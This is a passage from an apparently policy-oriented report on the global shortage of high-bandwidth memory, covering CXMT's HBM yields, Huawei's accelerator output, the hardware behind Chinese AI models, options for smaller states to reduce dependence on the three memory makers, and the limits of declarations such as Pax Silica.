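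Yield is the more urgent problem. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, against about 70% at SK hynix, according to Reuters sources quoted in The Standard. CXMT therefore needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of good chips. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, a yield of 25% would mean CXMT bonded each layer correctly about 84% of the time. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese accelerator designers will buy expensive memory when they can't get enough cheaper memory.

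The United States also restricted more chipmaking equipment on the day it banned HBM, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. These controls have gaps. Patel and colleagues, who want stricter controls, found that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 and could still buy equipment for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers. CXMT can't get the best bonding machines, but it can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

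CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. It earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of HBM would earn far less if three-quarters of its chips were unusable. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, or 9% of its capacity. UBS estimated 230,000 wafers a month for SK hynix.

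### What the shortage cost in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Only a third of the accelerators with HBM have Chinese HBM.

| Memory | Ascend accelerators, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 510,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |

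In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would not be able to make even a million accelerators in 2026, because CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They were about right on Chinese HBM but did not foresee how many accelerators Huawei would build without any.

Counting accelerators overstates Huawei's computing power, because each of its accelerators is weak. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, dividing an accelerator's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make 1 to 2% as much as the United States.

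Satellite pictures help check what China has installed. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, to estimate how much electricity its computers use. It then used Huawei's sales to work out that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C accelerators and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The table compares Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) with its *Colossus 2* (2026), the entry for the largest American site. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

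| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for the computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. For each unit of computing power, it uses about two and a half times as much electricity and costs two and a half times as much, mainly because Huawei's processors are weaker. China has enough electricity for many more such sites, but not enough accelerators to fill them.

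### Memory or processors

Lack of memory explains only part of Huawei's disadvantage. Its processors come mostly from SMIC, the leading Chinese chip foundry, which can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines either. The United States restricted SMIC's equipment before it restricted HBM, so the effects of the two restrictions overlap.

Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Each has about 76% of an H100's computing power, so together they would have matched about 3.8 million H100s. That is over four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, but only a sixth of Nvidia's output. By this rough calculation, the memory shortage accounts for a factor of about four in Nvidia's 26-fold lead, and fewer and weaker processors account for the remaining factor of six.

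The effect of the memory cutoff could be smaller, because SMIC may not have been able to make 5 million accelerators. Its yields are well below TSMC's, and JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend accelerator takes about eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Memory matters much more once the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, and found that Nvidia would make about 200 times as much computing power:

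73 (usable HBM) × 2.7 (computing power per GB of HBM) ≈ 200

Epoch AI expects CXMT's growth to cut Nvidia's advantage in HBM to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's new processors would raise its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power. These projections leave out accelerators without HBM, such as the 950PR. Huawei could make more of those, but they are poorly suited to writing long answers for many users.

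In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers would put 600,000 wafers a month into HBM, more than twice SK hynix's present capacity. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. In that case, even with a large DRAM industry, China would have needed about six years to replace the three makers and would still be far behind.

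### Chinese models and the chips behind them

Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have trained most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, counted four Chinese models among the top five in August. It also cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

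That ratio may be too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about seven. Either way, the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in hardware.

This doesn't show that a country can train such models without the three makers, because Chinese companies have probably trained most of their best ones on Nvidia accelerators, which contain the three makers' HBM. Evidence about individual models is patchy. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend.

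The Information reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on Nvidia accelerators that included the Blackwell generation (summarised in Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). Moonshot reportedly wants more Blackwell chips for Kimi K3's successor. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents.

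DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Ascend accelerators for some of the training, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). But training has several stages, as the analyst Ryan Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), and Huawei didn't say which it meant. Nothing public establishes that DeepSeek used Ascend for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

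The best evidence for training on Chinese accelerators comes from the delivery company Meituan. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which keeps the amount of computation down. Cunningham estimates it as six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

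At that size, the run would take about 33 days on 50,000 Ascend 910Bs, so Meituan's account is plausible. The model is competent but not one of the best.

Meituan also said that memory was the main bottleneck, and that each of its accelerators had less than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800. Cunningham infers that they were 910Bs, which have 64 GB, or something similar. If so, much of their HBM was probably Korean, because Epoch AI counts the 910B among the products Huawei built with foreign memory. China's most impressive training run on domestic accelerators may therefore have depended on Samsung.

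### Serving users on Huawei's accelerators

Huawei does better with inference, where bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with figures from live traffic. The Ascend machines began answering after a median of 277 milliseconds, against 205 for a rival product that DeepSeek didn't name, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. At the same prices to users, each Ascend brought in about 37% as much revenue per hour as one of the rival's chips, so DeepSeek would need about 2.7 Ascends to replace each rival chip.

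Cunningham had estimated in the summer that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three 950DTs, so the two figures roughly agree. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten 950DTs. Epoch AI thinks most 950DTs contain HBM from CXMT and XMC. If so, DeepSeek's service is the first good evidence that a leading AI company can run a popular model on memory from outside the three makers.

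The lag in models is also small partly for reasons that have little to do with chips. The Institute for Progress attributes much of this to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that this gives them about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. It expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the computing power that China can use in 2027.

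The United States could relax the cut-off without changing the HBM ban by letting companies sell finished accelerators to China. In January 2026 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s there, but disputes over the terms held up shipments. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also contain about 420 PB of HBM, twice the 2024 stockpile.

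The ban on HBM has clearly reduced how many accelerators China can make. Its effect on Chinese models is harder to see, because the companies that train them have had Nvidia accelerators, rented machines and Samsung's old memory. A clearer test will come in 2027, when Huawei has to rely mainly on Chinese HBM.

### What the case shows for a smaller state

China had a seller with spare HBM and nearly a year to buy it. A country that expected a ban today would find all three makers sold out, and no supplier could ship it 7 million stacks in a month. It would also need companies that could use the stacks. Loose stacks were valuable to Huawei because it designs accelerators and has access to factories that make processors and join them to memory, but most states have neither an accelerator designer nor access to such factories.

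A smaller state could not expect its market to protect it from being cut off. China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue, yet Samsung found other buyers for all the HBM it could make. Two years after the ban, the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT still had no volume production of HBM, even though it had capacity for 300,000 DRAM wafers a month, experienced engineers and nearby customers who badly needed HBM. A state that started without a DRAM industry would take far longer.

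DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham calculates that this fleet could plausibly meet current demand from DeepSeek's paying customers. If each of the 4,000 Nvidia accelerators had 288 GB of HBM, together they would hold about 1.2 PB, which the three makers produce in less than three hours. A smaller state could install that many accelerators before any cut-off, and they would keep working afterwards. It could run Chinese open-weight models on them, but it would have to rely on someone else to train newer ones.

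Countries that buy AI chips from Huawei still depend on the three makers. In September 2026, Malaysia was evaluating the Ascend 910C for its sovereign AI programme, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. But Huawei makes the 910C with foreign HBM from a stockpile that is running out, and customers in China already wait up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips.

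## What can one country do to depend less?

Most governments are more likely to face a long wait, a higher price or a sudden change in American policy than a deliberate attempt to cut them off, as China does. A government that wants to protect itself has to compare what each option costs, how soon it works, and which dependence it removes or leaves in place. The options that would remove the most dependence take the longest.

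### Founding a national memory maker

A national HBM maker could free a country from dependence on SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, but building one would take about a decade and could easily fail. The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT is the only recent entrant to reach a large scale. It started in 2016, began selling DRAM three years later and had built up losses of about 40 billion yuan ($5.7 billion) by mid-2025. After ten years it was still not producing HBM in volume.

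In 2009 the Japanese government put 30 billion yen into rescuing Elpida, the country's last large DRAM maker, but the company went bankrupt less than three years later when prices slumped. A company founded today would reach the market in the 2030s, possibly during another slump. It would also still need Dutch lithography machines, a company to package its stacks, and an accelerator designer willing to qualify them.

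A cheaper option is to develop a new kind of stacked memory and leave most of the manufacturing to others. SoftBank's subsidiary Saimemory is developing one with Intel, and they plan prototypes by early 2028 and sales around the end of the decade. If it works, Japan would own part of the design but would still need a manufacturer for the DRAM.

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposed law, gives the highest priority to a factory that would combine the most advanced processors with 3D packaging. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, puts the factory's cost at €30 billion and the public and private investment needed for the whole plan at €120 billion by 2035. The factory could make European accelerators possible, but it is not a memory plant, so Europe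 would still import the HBM for them.

### Hosting a plant

Attracting one of the three makers costs a government much less, because the company brings the technology and most of the money. According to Nikkei, Micron's new HBM plant in Hiroshima will cost 1.5 trillion yen ($9.6 billion), and the Japanese government will pay up to a third of that. Japan will have waited only two or three years for the first shipments.

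A government can't count on a plant to open on time, or at all. In 2024 Intel suspended projects in Germany and Poland, including a €30 billion factory that would have been the largest supported by the EU's first Chips Act, according to InfoCom's *Η Ε.Ε. ετοιμάζει νέο πλαίσιο για τη βιομηχανία των chips* (2026). The EU had hoped to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Its auditors now expect about 12%, and the current share is below 10%, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

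Even the United States, which set aside $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, has gained little memory production so far. Micron still makes less than 2% of its chips there.

A government has legal power over the output of a plant on its territory, including the power to block exports, but the company normally still chooses its customers. Micron's Hiroshima plant will supply customers that have contracts with the company, likely American accelerator designers whose chips TSMC packages in Taiwan. In return for its subsidy, a government could demand that the company reserve a share of the output for domestic buyers, and the government's best chance to do so is before it pays.

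### South Korea's own chip designers

South Korea hosts two of the three makers, and in June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced a plan to double the country's DRAM output within five years, according to *From K-Semiconductor to AI superpower* (Lin, 2026). But hosting the makers is not enough to secure supply, since Korean companies that design AI chips still have trouble finding memory.

On 23 November 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT met 24 Korean companies from the AI chip industry, including the designers FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DEEPX, along with the Korean offices of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to the ministry's account in Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI반도체 글로벌 협력 확대·공급망 안정화 논의*, the construction of AI data centres had sharply raised demand for HBM, low-power DRAM and the boards on which chips are mounted. Start-ups and small designers, which buy in small quantities, were struggling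 to get parts and control their costs.

The companies made the fairly modest request that Korean memory makers exchange information with them about supply and demand and cooperate more closely. Eastmoney's *AI芯片企业呼吁韩国构建本土内存供应链* (2026), relaying a Korean report, adds that they wanted a domestic supply chain in which Korean companies could grow together. Lee Do-gyu, the senior ministry official at the meeting, promised regular meetings and help with parts, but no reserved supply of memory.

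The quantities involved are tiny. FuriosaAI's current chip, RNGD, has 48 GB of HBM3, and the first production batch was 4,000 cards, according to Dong-Ilbo's *퓨리오사AI, NPU ‘RNGD’ 양산 돌입··· ‘한국 넘어 세계시장 향한다’* (2026). The whole batch needed:

4,000 × 48 GB = 192,000 GB, or 0.19 PB

The three makers produce that much HBM in less than half an hour, but such customers matter very little to them. Rebellions had revenue of 32 billion won last year, according to The Korea Times' *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (2026). SK hynix took in 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, or about 32 billion won every 40 minutes.

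Memory makers prefer large customers that have bought steadily for years and can forecast their needs, as ZDNet Korea's *메모리 품귀 '장기화' 진입… 韓 팹리스 수급난 고조* explains. The better-known Korean chip designers expected a shortage in 2026 and started securing memory in 2025. Companies with less production history got lower priority. Some went to Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese DRAM maker, and some could supply only the samples they had already promised.

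FuriosaAI's next chip will be a harder test. The company plans to put 12 HBM stacks on it, totaling 576 GB of capacity and 48 TB/s of bandwidth, and to sell it from 2028 (전, 2026, *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?*). That is 4 TB/s per stack, which only HBM4E reaches, so FuriosaAI will be competing with the largest designers for the newest memory.

FuriosaAI says it will be able to get enough memory once it has a competitive product. That is doubtful, because the memory makers want to see a production record first, and FuriosaAI can't establish that record without memory. People in the industry told 전 that FuriosaAI probably hired the American company Broadcom to manage production partly because Broadcom can get scarce parts. A Korean chip designer may therefore need an American company's help to get memory made in Korea.

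Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Rebellions raised 640 billion won ($448 million) in March 2026. The same month, the head of South Korea's financial regulator said the National Growth Fund would supply 50 trillion won (Financial Services Commission, *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry*, 2026).

South Korea has done much better as a buyer of Nvidia's accelerators. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four large Korean companies, and its need for Korean memory probably helped. Hosting memory makers has improved South Korea's place in Nvidia's queue but has done little to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

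The South Korean government could do more for the country's chip designers by requiring the two Korean HBM makers to reserve some memory for them each year. One day of world HBM output, about 10 PB, would be enough for more than 50 batches the size of FuriosaAI's first, and reserving that much would barely reduce Nvidia's supply. So far, the government has let the companies choose their customers.

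### A stock of finished accelerators

Any state with enough money can buy accelerators before a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that each one in a large cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the data centre. At that price, a small state could buy 1,000 for $30 million to $50 million. Running at a third of their peak speed, 1,000 B300s could train a model like Llama 3 70B in about six weeks.

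Nvidia could probably deliver 1,000 accelerators within months. A foreign government can stop further deliveries but can't easily take back the accelerators already in the country.

The stock loses value quickly, though. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts accelerators with the fibre-optic cables laid during the internet boom of the 1990s, which stayed useful long after the companies that built them failed. If the cost of a frontier model keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a stock large enough for a frontier training run today will cover about a twelfth of such a run in two years. It would still run existing models, so it protects public services better than it protects frontier training.

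Accelerators also break. During Meta's Llama 3 training run, HBM faults caused 72 interruptions, a rate that would affect about 3% of the accelerators over a year. Some faults disappear after a restart, but a state that expects a long supply cut-off should still buy spare accelerators. It should also use its stock in the meantime so that its engineers learn to maintain it.

Most states couldn't use a stockpile of loose HBM stacks, though it might seem cheaper. Designers build each processor for a particular generation of memory, and HBM4 has twice as many data pins as HBM3E.

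Matching stacks to processors is also getting harder. Lee Kangwook, an SK hynix vice-president, said in February 2026 that HBM was changing from a commodity into a custom product (The Asia Business Daily, *Industrial Landscape Shifts Amid Custom Memory Competition*, 2026). A stack with a base die made for one customer may be useless to another.

A state without an accelerator designer like Huawei should store finished accelerators rather than loose memory stacks, which can become unusable in storage. Designers move to a new generation of memory about every two years, and soon nobody makes new processors for the old one. Loose stacks can also absorb moisture, which may crack them when a factory heats them for soldering, so manufacturers seal them in dry packaging with a limited shelf life.

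### Buying ahead with deposits

A government could instead pay now for later deliveries, as the large cloud companies do. The HBM for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $880 million at the price TrendForce expects for 2027. An agreement to buy that amount every year for five years would cost about $4.4 billion, with a deposit at the start. The first stacks would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

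A deposit with a memory maker makes sense only for a country that has a chip designer that can use the memory. The Netherlands has Axelera AI, whose chips could go into one of the planned EU gigafactories, according to Lupa.cz's *Dominance Nvidie není zdravá*. Most countries would do better to pay a deposit to Nvidia or a cloud company. Neither kind of agreement protects the buyer from an export ban, because the supplier has to obey its government.

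Several small states could place one large order together, as the EU could for its planned gigafactories. In its evaluation of the first Chips Act, the Commission found that Europe's small, fragmented orders and poorly coordinated purchasing had weakened the case for producing chips there.

The new law may not fix this for HBM. It would let the Commission buy on behalf of several states in a crisis, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026). But memory makers sell their output a year or more ahead, so by the time the EU declared a crisis there would be little left to buy. States would have to pool their orders before a crisis to get the full benefit.

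Countries that order together can get supplies sooner, but a joint order can't make a factory produce more, as the EU found when it bought Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission ordered for all member states, so small countries didn't have to bid against large ones, and it paid part of the price in advance. But AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses that the Commission expected in the first quarter of 2021.

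### Renting computing power abroad

Renting accelerators is the cheapest way to train a model occasionally. Meta used 6.4 million hours of H100 time to train Llama 3 70B. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $19 million, which many ministries could afford. If machines are available, the work could start within weeks, and the government would not own idle hardware afterwards.

Machines may not be available in a shortage, since the largest technology companies can reserve scarce capacity years ahead (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). Changing providers is also expensive for a customer that has adapted its data, security procedures and staff to one company's systems. A government can reduce that cost by keeping its data and software portable and splitting its work between two providers.

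A government that rents access to a finished model depends even more on others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. The US government could restrict access to rented accelerators in the same way.

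Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access. A provider's guarantee alone would help little in a case like this one, because the American government gave the order. The state would also need a commitment from Washington.

### Accelerators that use other memory

Some accelerators use little or no HBM. One group relies on SRAM, a fast memory that sits on the processor itself, so the data never have to cross to a separate stack. The drawback is size. FuriosaAI's RNGD has 256 MB of SRAM that delivers 384 TB/s, according to Lupa.cz, about 250 times the bandwidth of its HBM. But the SRAM holds less than a hundredth as much as the HBM. To keep the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B in SRAM at one byte each, an operator would need:

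70,000 MB / 256 MB ≈ 273 chips

Nvidia in effect bought the start-up Groq around the end of 2025 and now sells a product of this kind, the Groq 3 LPX, which is designed to run models quickly.

The other group uses cheaper DRAM. FuriosaAI has a version of RNGD with GDDR, the memory in gaming graphics cards, according to ZDNet Korea's *'9년 뚝심' 퓨리오사AI, 양산 칩 내놓고 실증 시험대 올라* (2026). Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN signed up as its first large customer. These products are also for running models. Huawei's 950PR probably belongs in the same group.

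The best evidence that anyone can train a language model without HBM comes from a national programme. In 2023 researchers in Abu Dhabi trained Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion weights, on machines from the American company Cerebras. Each Cerebras processor fills an entire silicon wafer and carries tens of gigabytes of SRAM. The weights stay in boxes of ordinary memory outside the processor, and the machine streams them in one layer at a time. Jais saw 395 billion tokens, which gives:

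6 × 13 billion × 395 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

That is about one two-hundredth of the computation used to train Llama 3 70B. In late 2024 Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, showed that one machine could begin training a model with a trillion weights, though finishing such a run would take far more computation. The method works for a national language model of moderate size, but nobody has publicly shown a frontier model trained this way.

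A state that buys AI accelerators with ordinary DRAM instead of HBM usually still depends on the three makers, which produce nearly all GDDR and most LPDDR. These accelerators use scarce factory capacity more efficiently, because ordinary DRAM takes much less wafer area per bit than HBM. That advantage could shrink if large chip designers also use more ordinary DRAM. ZDNet Korea reports that people in the Korean industry expect Nvidia to use more LPDDR to save power, which would leave less for small chip companies. TSMC also makes many of these accelerators, and American export rules cover the fastest ones.

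### Training with less memory

Better software can reduce the memory that training needs, and it requires only engineers' time. *MegaTrain* and *FORGE* showed this on single accelerators, and large developers do it too. Moonshot trained its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 in 2025 with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average for each weight where Adam keeps two. By the earlier count, this lowers the memory needed from 12 bytes per weight to 8.

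These savings matter most to a state with few accelerators. A frontier training run needs its accelerators mainly for arithmetic and bandwidth, so total memory capacity is rarely the limit. For example, a trillion weights at 12 bytes each take up 12 TB, while 100,000 accelerators with 288 GB each have 28,800 TB.

This is also why customers accept shorter stacks. A stack's bandwidth doesn't depend on the number of DRAM layers, so one with 8 layers can deliver data as fast as one with 12. Compare 100,000 accelerators that have 12-layer stacks with the 150,000 that a designer could build from the same DRAM chips in 8-layer stacks:

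| | 12-layer stacks | 8-layer stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| HBM per accelerator | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Total HBM | 28.8 PB | 28.8 PB |
| Total arithmetic and bandwidth | 1 | 1.5 |

董 reports that SK hynix gave investors much the same explanation. Nvidia has also reportedly relaxed its bandwidth requirement for HBM4 so that more of the makers' output will pass. Shorter stacks are easier to make. If each layer succeeds 95% of the time, 66% of 8-layer stacks are good, compared with 54% of 12-layer stacks.

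One drawback is that the designer needs 50% more processors, and 50% more base dies and packaging, which are themselves scarce. Another is that an accelerator with less memory can hold fewer conversations at once when it serves users. With Llama 3 70B loaded at 2 bytes per weight, an accelerator with 288 GB has room left for three 128,000-token conversations, but one with 192 GB has room for only one. A government buying mainly for training could accept the smaller version to get its machines sooner, while one that wants to run a public chatbot should be more careful.

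### Using open-weight models

A state can also give up frontier training, by far its largest need for HBM, and run models that others have published. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, takes up 2.8 TB when each weight is stored in one byte, so it would fit in ten accelerators with 288 GB of HBM each. Two servers with eight of these accelerators each would have 4.6 TB, leaving room for users' conversations, and would cost less than $1 million at the prices above. A popular service would need many more servers, but still far fewer than a frontier training run.

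A foreign government can't switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry can also adapt it to its country's language and laws with little hardware, but the country still depends on whoever publishes the next model.

That dependence is political as well as technical, since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Some governments will not want to use Chinese models in sensitive work, and either Beijing or the companies could decide to stop publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

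The best open-weight models are also weaker at some tasks that matter to a state. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks, which matter to defenders as well as attackers. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. This gap matters less to a government that wants AI to translate documents than to one that wants AI to defend its power grid.

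### Which options suit which state

The table assumes that the rich middle power can spend several billion dollars over five years and has universities and some chip companies. The small state can spend tens of millions and has no chip industry and little influence over suppliers.

| Option | Cost and time | Dependence that remains | Rich middle power | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a memory maker | tens of billions of dollars, about ten years | foreign machines, packaging, designers | too slow and risky alone | out of reach |
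| Host a plant | billions in subsidies, two to four years or more | the maker's choice of customers | worthwhile if the subsidy buys a reserved share | out of reach |
| Stock accelerators | $30,000 to $50,000 each, months | new generations, spare parts | buy some every year | about 1,000, bought early |
| Pay deposits | hundreds of millions of dollars, from 2028 | export rules | yes, preferably with other states | only in a joint order |
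| Rent abroad | about $20 million for a model like Llama 3 70B, weeks | the provider and its government | for occasional large runs | the main way to train |
| Use other memory | depends on the product, now for running models | ordinary DRAM, TSMC | for public services | if a supplier offers good support |
| Train with less memory | engineers' time, immediately | computing power | yes | mainly for adapting models |
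| Use open-weight models | under $1 million to start, immediately | foreign developers | as a fallback | the main option |

The middle power's hardest choice is whether to subsidise a memory plant or buy accelerators. The 500 billion yen (about $3.2 billion) that Japan may pay towards Micron's plant would buy roughly 65,000 to 110,000 accelerators, including the data centres to house them. The accelerators would be useful much sooner, but the plant could keep producing memory for decades. For a country that mainly wants to train and run AI in the next five years, accelerators are the better purchase unless Micron offers a guaranteed share of the plant's output.

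The small state should spend first on accelerators, because it can't buy them after a ban. It can wait to rent computing capacity until it has a model to train. But it should download the best open-weight models as they appear, since storage costs very little and the publishers may stop offering them.

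## What do existing alliances and trade rules commit states to?

By December 2026 governments had signed several declarations about AI supply chains, in addition to trade rules that go back to 1947. None of these obliges anyone to supply HBM to a country that is short of it.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that wants to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to depend less on China. Seven countries signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026): the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom.

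MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that fourteen countries belonged to Pax Silica by early May 2026 and that ten more signed in the week of a summit in June. The EU also joined that week, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories in August. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026) reported that Paraguay signed in October, bringing the total to at least 26 if the EU counts as one. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

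The *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest to promising supply where its signatories write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies shaping the AI economy. It gives no quantities or dates and doesn't define a trusted partner. It lists "compute and semiconductors" among the areas for cooperation but never mentions memory. It also doesn't mention export licences, so nothing in it exempts a member such as the United Arab Emirates from the American licence requirement for advanced accelerators.

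The signatories also want to coordinate against "the market distortions of overcapacity". They probably had Chinese factories in mind, but within a year the US trade office was making the same complaint about the planned chip factories of South Korea, a founding member. For a country short of memory, this part of the declaration is more likely to hurt than help.

The Pax Silica declaration isn't legally binding. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a document counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. The signatories "believe", "encourage" and "endeavor", and the text has no enforcement clause.

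Governments can still achieve much without a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't binding either, yet most of its members write its detailed list of goods into their own export laws. Pax Silica has no comparable list, so its members have nothing specific to put into law.

### The declarations of June and November 2026

The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is mainly about AI policy. Governments of 35 countries signed it, ten more than had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by August. The signatories favour regulation that encourages innovation and investment, and they intend to work together on data centres and "expand access to AI compute". They also want to develop "trusted semiconductor ecosystems", but they do not promise to supply one another with chips.

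On 15 November ten members, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. The declaration uses "super intelligence" where other governments would write "artificial intelligence", because President Trump renamed the technology by executive order, as Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains.

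The ten governments agreed on which sensitive technologies they should keep from adversaries, but they did not address how members should divide scarce goods among themselves. Their definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include HBM. It covers components of AI systems whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage".

They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation. That group could discuss memory, but the declaration sets no deadlines and gives the groups no powers.

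### Pax Silica and the memory shortage

In May 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told Nikkei Asia that the memory shortage was "a key priority" for the group, according to MacDailyNews' *Trump admin looks to ease memory chip crunch with supply chain bloc* (2026). He said Pax Silica offered a framework for starting projects that would help, such as a 4,000-acre industrial hub on the Philippine island of Luzon.

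The hub would do little to increase the supply of HBM. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, suggests using it for mineral refining, manufacturing and the final packaging of chips. But the makers are short of clean rooms for DRAM, and nobody has announced a DRAM factory on Luzon. The hub's other uses are also uncertain, since Bean thinks the partnerships with companies still need to be finalised. After Helberg's visit in May, the Philippine army officer Rafael Munoz saw a gap between the diplomats' pledges and conditions on the ground.

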